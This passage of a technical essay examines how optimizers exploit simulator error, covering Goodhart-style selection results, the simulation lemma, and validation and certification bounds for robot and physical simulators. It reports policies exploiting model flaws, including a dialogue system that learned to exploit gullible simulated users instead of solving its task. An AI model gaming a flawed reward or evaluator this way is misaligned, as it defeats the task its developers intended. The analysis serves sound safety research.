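The options that pass an extremely high threshold are, on average, no better than options picked at random. If the tail of X is light enough instead, as it is for a normal distribution, and V has no upper limit, the average V of the options that pass grows without bound as the threshold rises. Kwa and colleagues also prove that with heavy tails, penalizing departures from a trusted policy does not rule out such failures, because a policy can gain an enormous score from a huge error that it produces very rarely.

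The reassuring result for light tails assumes that the error is independent of the true value, V. In a footnote, Kwa and colleagues describe a normally distributed V whose estimate is exact except when V lies between −1 and 1, where it has a normal error with a standard deviation of 2. The error averages zero at every value of V and its tail is light. Yet nearly all the options with extreme scores are mediocre, because only mediocre options have errors. Kwa and colleagues give the limit of these options' expected true value as 0. The limit is actually 1, because an option with V near 1 needs a smaller error to pass the threshold, but in either case stronger selection stops producing better options.

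Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the independence assumption in two cases. If true value and error are jointly normal, and true values vary more than errors, optimization still raises the true value even when the two are correlated. In the other case, the error is heavy-tailed and the true value tends to be low when the error is high. As the threshold rises, the expected true value falls to its minimum, so the selected options are worse than random ones. They built this correlation into the example, so it shows that optimization can make things worse, but not how often real simulators have errors of this kind.

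Neither theorem applies to the pendulum. If every amplitude up to 180° is equally likely, the probability that the error in the period exceeds a given size falls by a factor of ten for every additional 1.47T₀. This exponential tail is slightly too light for the heavy-tail theorem and slightly too heavy for the light-tail one. The true score and the error are also not independent, because the amplitude determines both.

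Many physical errors also have a maximum, such as the rotation error of a tossed cube, so the limit theorems can apply to them only approximately. But rare large errors can ruin a search before that maximum matters, as in the example with 1,000 designs. The errors in Acosta and colleagues' cube simulations roughly followed this pattern.

### The simulation lemma

A robot's policy chooses an action at every step, and each action affects the states that follow, so small errors can build up. The standard result on how much they matter is the simulation lemma (Kearns and Singh, 2002). Suppose a policy π earns a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. Its value V(π) is the expected sum of its rewards, with the reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. At γ = 0.99, mainly the next hundred or so steps count, and the value cannot exceed 100.

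For each state and action, the simulator assigns probabilities to the possible next states. Add up the absolute differences between these probabilities and the real ones, and let ε_T be the largest such total over all states and actions. If the simulator has the rewards right, the lemma gives

|V_real(π) − V_sim(π)| ≤ γε_T / (2(1 − γ)²).

Suppose the simulator misplaces 1% of the probability at each step. Then ε_T is 0.02, because the missing 1% counts once where it should be and once where it is. With γ = 0.99 the bound is 99, which is nearly useless for a value that lies between 0 and 100. Lobel and Parr found that the usual proof allows the total misplaced probability to grow beyond 100%. Their corrected bound,

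1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2)),

comes to 50 in this example. They also construct a pair of models that differ by exactly this amount, so no better bound is possible without further assumptions. An error of 1% per step really can halve a policy's value.

Both versions require a uniform bound, since ε_T is the largest difference over every state and action. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this maximum is hard to achieve or even to assess in practice. A more informative version replaces the maximum with an average and the inequality with an exact equation. *Model-Advantage and Value-Aware Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves an identity of this kind. With correct rewards, one can write it as

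V_real(π) − V_sim(π) = γ · E[Σ γᵗ e(s_t, a_t)],

where the sum runs over the steps t = 0, 1, 2 and so on. To find e(s, a), use the simulator to calculate the value of every possible next state. Average these values using the real probabilities, and subtract their average using the simulated probabilities. The result is negative if the simulator predicts a better next state than the robot will really reach.

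The expectation E in this equation is over the states s_t and actions a_t that π produces in the real world. Errors therefore count only in the states π visits, and they count on every visit. Tests under a different policy average over different states, so the average error can change a great deal even though the simulator stays the same. Training makes this worse because it adjusts the policy to increase V_sim. A change in the policy can raise V_sim by improving real performance or by leading the policy to states where e is more negative, and V_sim alone does not distinguish the two.

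Test results can partly carry over to a new policy if it behaves similarly to the one that produced the test data. In *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) assume that the new policy visits each state-action pair at most κ times as often as it appears in the test data. The error under the new policy is then at most κ times what the average error over the test data would imply. If the new policy visits states missing from the test data, no finite κ exists and, in their words, "the guarantee is void".

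Luo and colleagues state another version, which adds a penalty for the difference between the new policy and the one that collected the data. Suppose γ = 0.99 and the old policy turned left half the time in some state. If the new policy turns left more than 50.25% of the time there, the penalty alone exceeds 100 and the bound is useless. Without further assumptions, then, test data from another policy support almost no worst-case guarantee over long periods, though this does not mean that such a small change is dangerous.

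Dann and colleagues also write that an adversary searching for the policy with the largest gap between real and simulated value faces a problem closely related to ordinary training, with the simulator's error at each step as the reward. They note that a model can be 99% accurate on average and still fail on one crucial transition that a policy can learn to repeat.

### Policies that exploit approximate physics

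Optimizers exploit a simulator's model-form error as well as its bugs. One example is a robotic fish from ETH Zurich. In *All You Need Is Low Fidelity*, Maloney, Ramchandani and colleagues (2026) wanted to train a policy to swim toward a target. A detailed flow simulation would have been too slow, so they used a model that calculates the force on each part of the fish from that part's current velocity. The model has no wake, although a real fish gets much of its thrust from the vortices its tail sheds.

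In their model, thrust is proportional to the square of the tail's speed v, and v = 2πfA for a stroke of amplitude A and frequency f. Halving the amplitude and doubling the frequency leaves v unchanged, so a tiny, fast flutter produces as much thrust as a broad, slow stroke. A policy that controlled the motor directly converged on the flutter. Limiting the motor's speed did not prevent the flutter, because the policy reached the same speed with a smaller amplitude and a higher frequency.

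Maloney and colleagues had fitted the fluid model to swimming tests in which 92% of the power in the tail's velocity was below 4 Hz. For the flutter, only 44% was, so the policy had moved well outside the validation domain. They expected the flutter to fail in water but never tried it on the real fish, so the case doesn't show how much performance the real fish would have lost.

Another case concerns simulators that learn their model of the world from recordings. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) reports an attempt to rebuild such a simulator for ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. The rebuilt simulators were accurate on recordings held back from training, but policies trained in them fell in all 80 episodes when run in a physics simulation. In the learned simulators, at most 0.2% of 512 episodes with the same policies ended in a fall.

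The audit traces this to the data. None of the 10,000 recorded rows contained a fall, so the simulators had no falls to learn from. The simulated states and commands of the failed policies also lay 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the training data than those of the original authors' policy. The held-out recordings also showed only successful walking, so they could not reveal the problem. The simulators' accuracy on those recordings was an average-case result for a robot that already walked well.

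Simulated users have similar weaknesses. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) studied language models that play the user while a dialogue system learns. The simulated users tended to accept wrong answers or give away the right ones, and the dialogue system learned to exploit this instead of solving the task.

A simulator's errors can also count against a policy. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) examined benchmarks in which robots handle household objects. In one episode, the way the simulator computes contact caused a can's speed to rise from 0.2 to 22 m/s in one time step, while the robot was not touching it. This makes a robot that was supposed to put the can down look worse than it is. If the score rewarded throwing the can a long way, an optimizer would favor policies that cause the same error.

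### Why many policies work in the real world anyway

Engineers routinely train policies in simulators that are wrong in many respects, and many of those policies work on real robots. The fish is also an example of this. In a second design, Maloney and colleagues let the policy set only the size, shape and frequency of a rhythmic tail stroke, and they capped the frequency. In simulation, 97% of the power in the tail's velocity was then below 4 Hz, within the tested range.

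They ran this policy on the real fish in an outdoor pool without further training. The fish came within 5 cm of the target in 11 of 22 undisturbed runs and 5 of 8 disturbed runs, and within 20 cm in 13 undisturbed and 7 disturbed runs. Many of the misses involved targets to the side and slightly behind, which required a tighter turn than the fish could make in that pool. The fish also reached targets almost directly behind it, which the training had not included.

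The simulation lemma helps explain this success. The fluid model has large errors at high frequencies, but they do not enter the average if the policy cannot produce those frequencies. Maloney and colleagues likewise conclude that a simulator need only be accurate over the motions its controller can produce. They did not test the two designs on the real fish under equal conditions, so they could not show that the frequency ceiling caused the success. In the pool, the ceiling was also mistakenly set to 6 Hz instead of 4 Hz, and only 62% of the measured power was below 4 Hz.

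Feedback also helped the fish's policy, which acted 50 times a second and used the target's distance and direction from camera images, so it could correct an error in its course before the error grew. This may be why the policy worked despite a badly wrong model of the fish's motor. The simulated motor had a stiffness of 800 and followed commands almost perfectly, whereas a later fit to the real motor gave a stiffness of 5.4. In the lemma, e measures a difference in value, not position, and mistaking one state for another has little effect on the policy's value if it can easily recover from either.

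Engineers can reduce the remaining errors by measuring the robot carefully. *Too Much of a Good Thing* (2026) lists the quantities usually measured, including rotor inertia, joint friction, controller settings and the delay before a command takes effect. It warns that values fitted for one simulator may not suit another, as with the friction of the tossed cube.

Another common measure is to vary uncertain parameters during training so that the policy cannot rely on their exact values. Maloney and colleagues varied the fluid coefficients by 20% and the tail's stiffness by 15%. This covers parameter error better than model-form error. Every version of their simulated water still lacked a wake, so a flutter always produced the same thrust as a slow stroke of equal speed.

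A successful transfer shows that one policy stayed where the simulator was accurate enough, or could correct for its errors. The next policy trained in the same simulator may visit different states and may not meet either condition. When a safe policy is already running on the real system, engineers can use its records to decide whether to replace it. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) derives such a test, with a safety guarantee that does not depend on the quality of the simulator.

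## What must be assumed for a bound to hold at every state?

A uniform bound over a set S limits the simulator's error at every state an optimizer visits within S. When S contains infinitely many states, tests alone cannot supply such a bound. Suppose engineers have tested a simulator at states x₁, …, xₙ and found no error at any of them. Let d(x) be the distance from x to the nearest tested state. The error function δ(x) = c·d(x) is zero at every tested state, so it fits the test results for any value of c, and a large enough c makes the error as large as we like at any untested state.

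More tests don't remove the problem, because the same construction works for any finite number of tests. Assuming that the error is continuous doesn't help either, because c·d(x) is continuous for every c. Engineers who test at random states can use concentration inequalities to bound how often large errors occur under the sampling distribution, but this weaker guarantee doesn't rule out a large error at some particular state.

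Every uniform bound on such a set therefore depends on an assumption about reality. The assumption may concern how fast the error can change, how large the unmodeled disturbances can be, what form the missing term takes, or which laws of physics apply. To judge a bound, we have to ask why we should believe its assumption holds at untested states.

### A limit on how fast the error can change

A common choice is to assume that the error has a Lipschitz constant L, the largest rate at which it can change per unit of distance between conditions. Then for every state x in S and every test x_i,

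|δ(x)| ≤ |δ(x_i)| + L‖x − x_i‖.

The error at any state is at most the error at the nearest test plus L times the distance to that test. If engineers know L, a finite number of tests can cover infinitely many states.

The number of tests can still be enormous. Suppose S is a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, L is 1, and the added term may not exceed 0.1. Dividing each side into k equal parts and testing at the center of each small cube takes k^d tests. The corners of the small cubes are farthest from a test, at a distance of √d/(2k), so k must be at least 5√d.

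| Dimensions | Parts per side | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 64 |
| 3 | 9 | 729 |
| 6 | 13 | 4.8 million |
| 10 | 16 | 1.1 × 10¹² |
| 12 | 18 | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ |

Halving the tolerance in ten dimensions multiplies the number of tests by about 1,000. The state of a robot arm with six joints already has 12 dimensions, an angle and a speed for each joint.

A better arrangement of the tests would reduce these numbers, but ten dimensions would still require at least 3.9 billion tests. Every point of the cube must lie within 0.1 of a test, and comparing volumes gives this minimum for any arrangement. With fewer tests, d(x) would be a counterexample, because it is zero at every test, has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and exceeds 0.1 somewhere.

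The bound also depends on having the right L. For the 1 m pendulum, the error in the period grows by at most 0.0095 seconds per degree at amplitudes up to 90°. Nine tests, at 5°, 15° and so on up to 85°, therefore determine the error to within 0.05 seconds anywhere in that range. But an engineer who has tested only up to 20° will have found no slope steeper than 0.0016 seconds per degree. If she uses that as L, her bound at 90° is 0.13 seconds, while the true error is 0.36 seconds. The slope grows without limit as the amplitude approaches 180°, so no L is valid for all amplitudes up to 180°.

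### Simulation-gap functions

*Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function* (Sangeerth and Jagtap, 2025) applies a Lipschitz assumption to robot control. Let f(x, u) be the state that a simple model predicts one time step after state x under control input u, and let f̂(x, u) be the modeled system's next state. A simulation-gap function γ(x, u) is an upper bound on the difference between them at every state and input. Because the bound varies with the state, a controller can steer the robot close to an obstacle where the model is good and keep it farther away where the model is poor.

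To construct γ, they cover the set of states with balls of radius ε_x around sample states and the set of inputs with balls of radius ε_u around sample inputs. They run both systems for one step from every sampled pair. Then they train a neural network γ* to lie above the observed gap at every sample while staying as low as possible, and they hold the network's own Lipschitz constant to a chosen value L₁. If the true gap has Lipschitz constants L_x for the state and L_u for the input, then at every state and input,

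|f̂(x, u) − f(x, u)| ≤ γ*(x, u) + L₁√(ε_x² + ε_u²) + L_x ε_x + L_u ε_u.

The last three terms form a margin that accounts for the distance to the nearest sample. A control engineer can then treat the real system as the simple model plus an unknown disturbance no larger than this sum, and apply standard design methods.

In one case study, a wheeled robot that can move sideways had to reach a target without hitting obstacles. A controller designed from the simple model alone hit an obstacle, while one that allowed for the gap reached the target. In the other case study, a controller that allowed for the gap kept a motorized pendulum within its permitted angles.

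However, f̂ was a more detailed simulator, not a physical system. It was Gazebo for the robot and PyBullet for the pendulum. The theorem therefore bounds the difference between two models, as Oden and Prudhomme's method does, and does not include the detailed simulator's own error. Sangeerth and Jagtap assume that the detailed simulator closely resembles reality and leave real systems to future work.

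The bound is also loose. For the wheeled robot, the reported constants give a margin of about 0.20 to allow for what might happen between samples, while the fitted part, γ*, is at most 0.11. The margin therefore makes up most of the bound, and the robot can move only 0.3 in one step.

Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, found that an earlier version of the method wrongly assumed that the same state and input always lead to the same next state. Gazebo breaks this assumption because it adds random errors to sensors and motors. When they ran a controller based on the earlier bound 1,000 times from the same starting point, the simulated TurtleBot robot collided with an obstacle in 44 runs.

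The new version bounds the gap between the simple model's prediction and the detailed simulator's average behavior, which is estimated from 1,000 repetitions at each sample. The new controller had no collisions in 1,000 runs. The reported confidence is 95.95% for the TurtleBot and 93.8% for a pendulum. The detailed system was again a simulator.

These percentages apply to the average path, not to each run. The proof uses Chebyshev's inequality to bound how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average, but only for one state and input at a time. This gives some confidence about a state chosen in advance but not about all states at once, so a search over millions of states could still find exceptions.

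The reported limit on the TurtleBot's position error is 0.11 per step, but the robot can move only 0.01 in that time. No controller could guarantee reaching a target against disturbances 11 times as large as the robot's own movement, so the 1,000 runs without a collision are better evidence for the controller than the bound is. Covering the robot's three-dimensional set of states would also take at least 4.9 million balls of the stated radius. Testing 441 inputs 1,000 times each for every ball would take over two trillion simulator steps, far too many for the reported 8.7 hours on a desktop computer. Presumably the sampling was sparser than the theorem requires, or it used a shortcut, such as assuming that the robot moves the same way anywhere on a flat floor.

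Both papers estimate the Lipschitz constants from samples, which is why Sangeerth and colleagues call their Lipschitz assumption "not restrictive". But the impossibility argument also applies to L. The steepest slope between sampled points is a lower limit on L, and a finite sample cannot provide an upper limit. Estimating L from data therefore still requires extrapolation, but of the error's slope instead of the error itself.

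### Enlarging the disturbances until the model covers the data

Engineers can add disturbances to the model instead of limiting the slope of the error, and find how large these disturbances must be to account for all their measurements. At each time step, the disturbance may take any value in a set W, so the model predicts a set of possible outputs, called the reachable set. A model is reachset conformant if its reachable sets contain every output that the real system can produce, at every time step and for every starting state and sequence of inputs. If the reachable sets of such a model never touch an unsafe region, the real system cannot enter that region.

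Althoff and Dolan introduced the idea in 2012. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (Lützow and Althoff, 2024) describes how to fit such a model. The engineer starts with an ordinary model, decides where disturbances may enter it, and leaves their sizes open. An optimization program, which is linear when the model's equations are given, then finds the sizes for which the reachable sets are as small as possible but still contain every measurement. Any physics missing from the model makes W larger. The definition covers everything the system can do, but Lützow and Althoff point out that with a finite number of samples, conformance can "not be proven in general".

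Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026), in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, work out what finite data can support. Suppose the engineer has n recordings, the fit adjusts d sizes, and future runs come independently from the same distribution as the recordings. The probability that the model covers a new run is then, on average, at least

1 − d/(n + 1).

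They also derive a stronger statement and illustrate it with a pendulum model that has five adjustable sizes. With 500 recordings, they can be more than 99.9999% confident that the model covers at least 95% of new runs. Raising the coverage to 98% takes about 1,160 recordings. In a test on measured data from a large KUKA industrial robot, models fitted to 200 recordings covered about 98% of new ones.

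Unlike the grid, this method does not need more recordings just because the system has more dimensions. The number depends on d, which the engineer chooses. The guarantee is weaker, because it is an average-case bound on whole runs and, as Lützow and colleagues note, does not hold under changed operating conditions. A uniform bound requires assuming that W contains every disturbance the system will ever meet.

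In *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026) recorded eight tests of a real car brake on a test bench, with hot, cold, wet and corroded disks. They fitted a model to six of the tests, and its reachable sets contained the measurements from the other two. This is encouraging, but with six adjustable sizes and six tests, the formula guarantees an average coverage of only 1 − 6/7, or 14%. They say that a useful guarantee would need many more tests, including tests with different pressure commands.

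Next, they doubled one of the gains in the brake's pressure-controller software. Pressure built up faster, and the old reachable sets no longer covered it between 0.2 and 0.4 seconds. With one new test, they could enlarge the disturbances enough for the model to cover the new behavior. When a design changes and there are no new data, Lützow and colleagues suggest enlarging W by a margin based on engineering judgment, but they acknowledge that there is no statistical guarantee without new measurements.

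Disturbances can also exceed the assumed limits when nobody has changed the system. *Staying on Spec* (2026) compares the disturbances in 60 maritime trials in waves with the set assumed in the calculations, and reports that two trials had disturbances outside that set. The assumption behind the calculations was therefore false, although the vessel may still have stayed within its computed reachable set, which allows for worst-case combinations.

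### Keeping every model that fits the data

The methods so far take the model's parameters as fixed, or choose a single best value for each. Another family keeps every set of parameter values that agrees with the measurements, given assumed limits on the measurement errors. Liu, Schürmann and Althoff (2021) note in *Reachability-based Identification, Analysis, and Control Synthesis of Robot Systems* that in an earlier study on real robot arms, often no parameter values agreed with all the data, and the engineers had to widen the assumed limits by hand.

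Bound-to-bound data collaboration, a method used mainly in combustion chemistry, treats such a conflict as a finding. The method uses intervals rather than probabilities. Each measurement i supplies an interval from a_i to b_i that should contain the true value. The feasible set consists of all parameter values θ for which the simulator's output lies inside every interval. If the set is empty, the model, the data or both must be wrong. Otherwise, the prediction for a new condition is the interval between the smallest and largest outputs that the feasible parameters produce.

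Li, Hegde and colleagues (2019), in *Representing Model Discrepancy in Bound-to-Bound Data Collaboration*, extend the method to cases where the data are sound and the model is at fault. They add a discrepancy term, so that each measurement requires

a_i ≤ f(x_i, θ) + δ(x_i) ≤ b_i, with δ(x) = c₁Φ₁(x) + … + c_mΦ_m(x).

The analyst chooses the functions Φ, for example powers of x, and the data jointly constrain the coefficients c and θ. To make a prediction, the computer finds the smallest and largest values of f + δ over all feasible combinations of c and θ. The interval between them is guaranteed to contain the true value if some feasible combination describes reality at the new condition as well as at the tested ones. The bound therefore depends on the assumed form of δ instead of on a Lipschitz constant.

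The test case was a ball attached to a spring. In the "true" system a weak damping force slows the ball, but the model leaves the damping out. The data were 20 synthetic measurements of position between times 0 and 3. Without a discrepancy term, no value of the spring's stiffness made the model agree with all the data.

When the measurements were accurate to ±0.1, adding a constant discrepancy was enough to remove the conflict. But the feasible stiffness range was then 0.20 to 0.21, which excluded the true value of 0.25, and some of the prediction intervals missed the true position. A discrepancy that changed linearly with time gave correct intervals. More accurate measurements, to ±0.05, showed that the constant and linear forms of δ were both wrong, because both conflicted with the data and only a quadratic or cubic form removed the conflict.

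An analyst who is unsure of the form can add more functions. This can widen the prediction interval but never narrow it, because every combination that was feasible before is still feasible with the new coefficients set to zero. Beyond time 3, where the data ended, the limits on δ spread apart quickly, and faster for the cubic than for the quadratic.

A second example used hydrogen burning in air, with 21 chemical reactions in the "true" system and five in the model. The data were 15 synthetic measurements at different temperatures, pressures and fuel mixtures. With measurements accurate to 1%, a linear discrepancy removed the model's conflict with the data. Its intervals were right for the one prediction inside the tested range and for two of the four outside it. The two it got wrong had richer fuel mixtures than any in the data. A quadratic discrepancy was right in all five cases. Li and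 colleagues could see which form was adequate only because they had built the true system themselves.

### Where the error jumps

Assuming a Lipschitz constant is reasonable as long as a system keeps behaving the same way. The assumption fails when the behavior changes abruptly and the simulator does not reproduce the change or puts it in the wrong place.

No finite L exists for a rod that buckles. A simple simulator of a straight spring-steel rod, 1 m long, 1 cm thick and hinged at both ends, assumes that the rod stays straight and only gets shorter when its ends are pressed together. This is correct up to a load of about 970 newtons, at which the rod buckles. At a load 1% higher, its middle moves sideways by about 9 cm. The sideways movement grows with the square root of the excess load, so its slope with respect to load is infinite at the critical load. Tests on a perfectly straight rod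 at loads up to 950 newtons would show no sideways movement and no sign that the rod was about to buckle.

Stall is similar. As a wing's angle to the wind increases, its lift rises almost in proportion until the air separates from the upper surface and the lift drops. Thin airfoil theory, which assumes frictionless air, predicts that lift keeps rising. A phase change can produce a true jump. Water expands by about 9% when it freezes, and a simulator that treats water as a liquid at every temperature misses all of that expansion.

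In robotics, contact causes such jumps. When Acosta and colleagues tossed a cube, a small change in the toss could make it come to rest on another face, so that its final orientation jumped. The error of any simulator that places this jump slightly differently also jumps. Steep but continuous changes cause difficulties too. The friction in the KUKA robot's joints reverses within a narrow range of speeds around zero, and for some of the models the calculation meant to limit their approximation error diverged.

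Engineers can deal with a known jump by dividing the states into regimes, each with its own equations and error limits. *Efficiently Obtaining Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Robotic Contact Tasks* (Tang and Althoff, 2024) does this for two real robot arms that press down on a wooden board. Its model has one regime for free movement and one for contact, and it adds a disturbance at the transition. In the model, when a robot touches the board at 0.2 m/s, the contact force jumps from zero to about 34 newtons, and each further millimeter of movement adds about 36 newtons.

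The model was fitted to ten recordings of one robot, five at 0.1 m/s and five at 0.2 m/s. Its reachable sets contained all the measurements at three speeds in between, which were not used in the fit. They did not contain all the measurements at 0.25 m/s, because the larger force tilted the robot's mounting. The model had no regime for a tilting mounting, and nothing in the recordings at lower speeds suggested that it needed one. Adding one recording at 0.25 m/s produced a model that covered the measurements at that speed and at 0.225 m/s.

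Dividing the states into regimes restores the bound if the engineers know every regime and can test each one. The bound then depends partly on the assumption that their list of regimes is complete.

### Variables that the simulator leaves out

The tilt of the mounting was also missing from the model's description of the robot's state, which recorded the position of the robot's tip, its vertical speed and the contact force. Every method in this section treats states with the same description as the same state. If a hidden variable z affects the outcome, the error is δ(x, z), and two tests with identical x can have different errors. No finite L allows this, because the distance between the two tests is zero.

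Repeating tests can reveal a hidden variable if it changes between tests. The brake model does not include how hot, wet or corroded the disk is. The engineers deliberately varied these conditions across eight tests with the same pressure command, so the effects appeared as scatter in the results, and the fit enlarged the disturbances to cover them. But they used the same disk and pads throughout. If another set of pads behaves differently, that difference is absent from all eight recordings, and a bound based on them may not hold for the next car.

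Engineers who suspect a hidden variable can vary it or add it to the state, though each added dimension makes a grid of tests much larger. They may also be unable to vary it in the laboratory, as with the high-temperature behavior of air that caused the Space Shuttle's trim error. If nobody suspects the variable and it stays constant in every test, engineers cannot detect its effect from the data.

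### Limits from physics

Some bounds need no assumption about smoothness. A pendulum that starts from rest on a 1 m rod can fall at most 2 m, so by conservation of energy its weight can never move faster than √(2g × 2 m), or 6.3 m/s. Friction and air resistance only slow it down. This limit holds at every amplitude, and we can derive it without testing the pendulum. For a release from 179°, the small-angle simulator predicts a top speed of 9.8 m/s, which must be too high by at least 3.5 m/s.

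Similarly, the 100 m/s ball in Paquette-Rufiange and colleagues' study cannot rise above 510 m in still air, whatever the law of air resistance. The simulator predicted about that height, so its prediction could hardly be too low. Bound-to-bound data collaboration can use such knowledge, because Li and colleagues let the analyst require δ or its slope to be positive or negative at chosen conditions. This requirement narrows the prediction, and the reason for it also holds outside the tested range.

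Physical limits also hold across many of the jumps where a Lipschitz bound fails. A tossed cube that hits a table, for example, cannot bounce away with more energy than it had before impact. A program can check the same rule while an optimizer is running. When the can in the household-robot benchmark shot away untouched, its kinetic energy grew about 12,000-fold in one time step. An energy check would have rejected that result before a search could exploit it.

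A limit of this kind can also supply a Lipschitz constant, L. The pendulum's weight never exceeds 6.3 m/s, so it moves at most 6.3 cm between two camera images taken a hundredth of a second apart. This L comes from a law that people have tested under a vast range of conditions, whereas an L estimated from samples is supported only by those samples.

These limits are better founded than an assumption of smoothness when engineers can account for all the energy that enters the system. A motor, a gust of wind or a compressed spring can add energy, and the limit is wrong if the calculation leaves it out. For example, a strong updraft could carry the ball above 510 m. For a robot, the engineer needs an upper limit on the power of its motors and on the energy stored in anything it might touch.

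The law must also restrict the quantity of interest. Energy conservation limits how fast the pendulum moves but sets no upper limit on its period. Many physical limits are also wide. The energy argument establishes only that the ball rises between 0 and 510 m. An engineer needs experimental data on air resistance to narrow that range.

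## Can experiments be aimed at the states where the simulator is most wrong?

Engineers usually fix their test conditions before the first test, but they can instead use each result to choose the next condition, steering the series toward the states where the simulator and reality disagree most. This lets them look for the worst errors, as an adversary would, before anyone relies on the simulator. The largest error in a set of conditions is the tightest uniform bound on that set, but if the search misses it, the largest error found is only a lower bound on the true maximum.

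*Rigorous Verification, Validation, Uncertainty Quantification and Certification through Concentration-of-Measure Inequalities* (Lucas, Owhadi and Ortiz, 2008) presents a certification method, developed at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), that is built around such a search. Certifying a system here means showing that its probability of failure is below a stated limit, such as one in a thousand.

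### How far one input can move the output

Suppose the output G(x) of a real system depends on n inputs, each with a known range. Hold all the inputs but one fixed, and change that one as much as its range allows. The largest movement of the output that this can produce, whatever the settings of the other inputs, is the subdiameter for that input:

D_i(G) = max |G(x) − G(x′)|, over all x and x′ that differ only in input i.

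The diameter of G combines the subdiameters:

D_G = √(D₁² + D₂² + … + D_n²).

The simulator F and the error G − F also have diameters. Suppose a pendulum's rod is between 0.9 and 1.1 m long and its amplitude is at most 90°. The periods then have these diameters, in seconds.

| Function | Subdiameter for amplitude | Subdiameter for length | Diameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| True period, G | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
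| Simulated period, F | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Error, G − F | 0.38 | 0.04 | 0.38 |

Since G = F + (G − F), changing one input moves G by at most the movement of F plus the movement of the error. This holds for every input, and the triangle inequality extends it to the diameters:

D_G ≤ D_F + D_{G−F}.

For the pendulum, 0.45 is less than 0.20 + 0.38 = 0.58. The split is useful because engineers can find D_F by running the simulator alone. Only the modeling-error diameter, D_{G−F}, requires experiments, each paired with a simulation of the same condition. Lucas and colleagues expect few experiments to be enough when the simulator is good, because G − F then varies much less than G.

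The modeling-error diameter measures how much the error varies, not how large it is. If a simulator's output is too low by the same amount everywhere, its modeling-error diameter is zero. The method therefore also needs the real system's average output, which accounts for any constant error.

### From a diameter to a probability of failure

Suppose the system fails when its output is at or below a threshold a. The margin M is the average output minus a, or zero if that difference is negative. McDiarmid's inequality says that if the inputs are random and independent, then for any r > 0,

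P(G ≤ E[G] − r) ≤ exp(−2r²/D_G²).

To prove this, we learn the inputs one at a time and update the expected output after each. The i-th update is zero on average and its possible values span at most D_i, so for any λ > 0 the average of exp(−λ × update) is at most exp(λ²D_i²/8). Multiplying these bounds over all the inputs gives exp(λ²D_G²/8), so the probability that the updates add up to −r or less is at most exp(−λr + λ²D_G²/8). Setting λ = 4r/D_G² minimizes this bound and gives the inequality.

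Setting r = M gives the probability of failure. Nobody knows D_G, but replacing it with something larger only loosens the bound. McKerns, Strand and colleagues (2012), in *Building a Framework for Predictive Science*, state the result as

P(failure) ≤ exp(−2M²/U²), where U = D_F + D_{G−F}.

An M/U ratio of 1.52 limits the probability of failure to 1%, 1.86 limits it to 0.1%, and 2.63 limits it to one in a million. If the engineers can obtain the average output, they need to know the range of each input but not how likely each value is.

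According to Lucas and colleagues, it would take about 3.5 million random tests without a simulator to show that a system fails less than once in a thousand uses. That figure allows for some failures among the tests. By the formula for repeated successes used earlier, about 6,900 tests with no failures would be enough to support the same claim at 99.9% confidence. Few programs could afford even that many tests of an expensive system.

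Lucas and colleagues also allow for inputs that the simulator leaves out. They repeat the experiment at identical settings and use the largest difference between repetitions as an additional subdiameter. This captures a hidden variable only if that variable changes between repetitions.

### Steel spheres and aluminum plates

Kidane, Lashgari and colleagues (2012), in *Rigorous Model-Based Uncertainty Quantification with Application to Terminal Ballistics, Part I*, tried the method on tool-steel spheres fired at aluminum plates. The inputs were the plate's thickness and the sphere's speed, and the output was the area of the hole. They took the gunner's point of view, so failure meant the sphere did not perforate the plate. They needed 40 tests to determine the modeling-error diameter and obtained M/U = 2.93.

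Putting 2.93 into the formula gives exp(−17.2), or about 3.5 × 10⁻⁸, which is one failure in 29 million shots. Kidane and colleagues report only a confidence of more than 99.9% in successful operation, for which a ratio of 1.86 would have been enough. The two results are compatible, but the 99.9% figure allows almost 30,000 times as many failures as the formula predicts.

The average output may explain the difference. When engineers estimate it from m samples, Lucas and colleagues subtract an allowance of D√(ln(1/ε′)/m) from the margin, where D is the diameter of the sampled function and ε′ is the accepted chance that the average is still too high. With ε′ = 0.001, the result would be "with 99.9% confidence, the probability of failure is at most 3.5 × 10⁻⁸". The confidence in the whole statement is 99.9%, however small the stated probability of failure is. In any case, the chance that 40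 tests missed the largest variation in the error is surely greater than one in 29 million.

Kidane and colleagues call their procedure "data-on-demand" because the search for the diameter determines which data to collect. An optimization algorithm searches for two conditions that differ in only one input and have the largest difference in simulator error. To evaluate a condition, the engineers run the simulator and fire a shot at the same thickness and speed, then subtract one result from the other. The algorithm uses the differences so far to propose the next condition. The 40 tests were therefore not a random sample, so counting the successes among them would not give a reliable estimate of how often the sphere fails.

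For such a search, the engineers must be able to produce the condition the algorithm selects. In *Part II* of the study, Adams, Lashgari and colleagues (2012) used a gas gun whose projectile speed they could measure accurately but not control. They fired stainless-steel spheres at 2.4 to 2.8 km/s and added the angle of the plate as a third input. The holes also varied considerably, because the metal sometimes tore and folded back like petals and sometimes came out as a plug.

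Adams and colleagues extended the method with martingale theory, which tracks how the expected output changes as random quantities become known. They used the known probability distribution of the gun's speed instead of searching over speeds. That is reasonable for this gun because nobody chooses its speed, but it doesn't protect against someone who can pick the speed at which the simulator is least accurate.

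### When someone chooses the inputs

McDiarmid's inequality requires independent random inputs. When an optimizer picks the thickness and the speed, neither is random, so the figure of one in 29 million no longer applies. The subdiameters are still valid because each is a maximum over the whole range.

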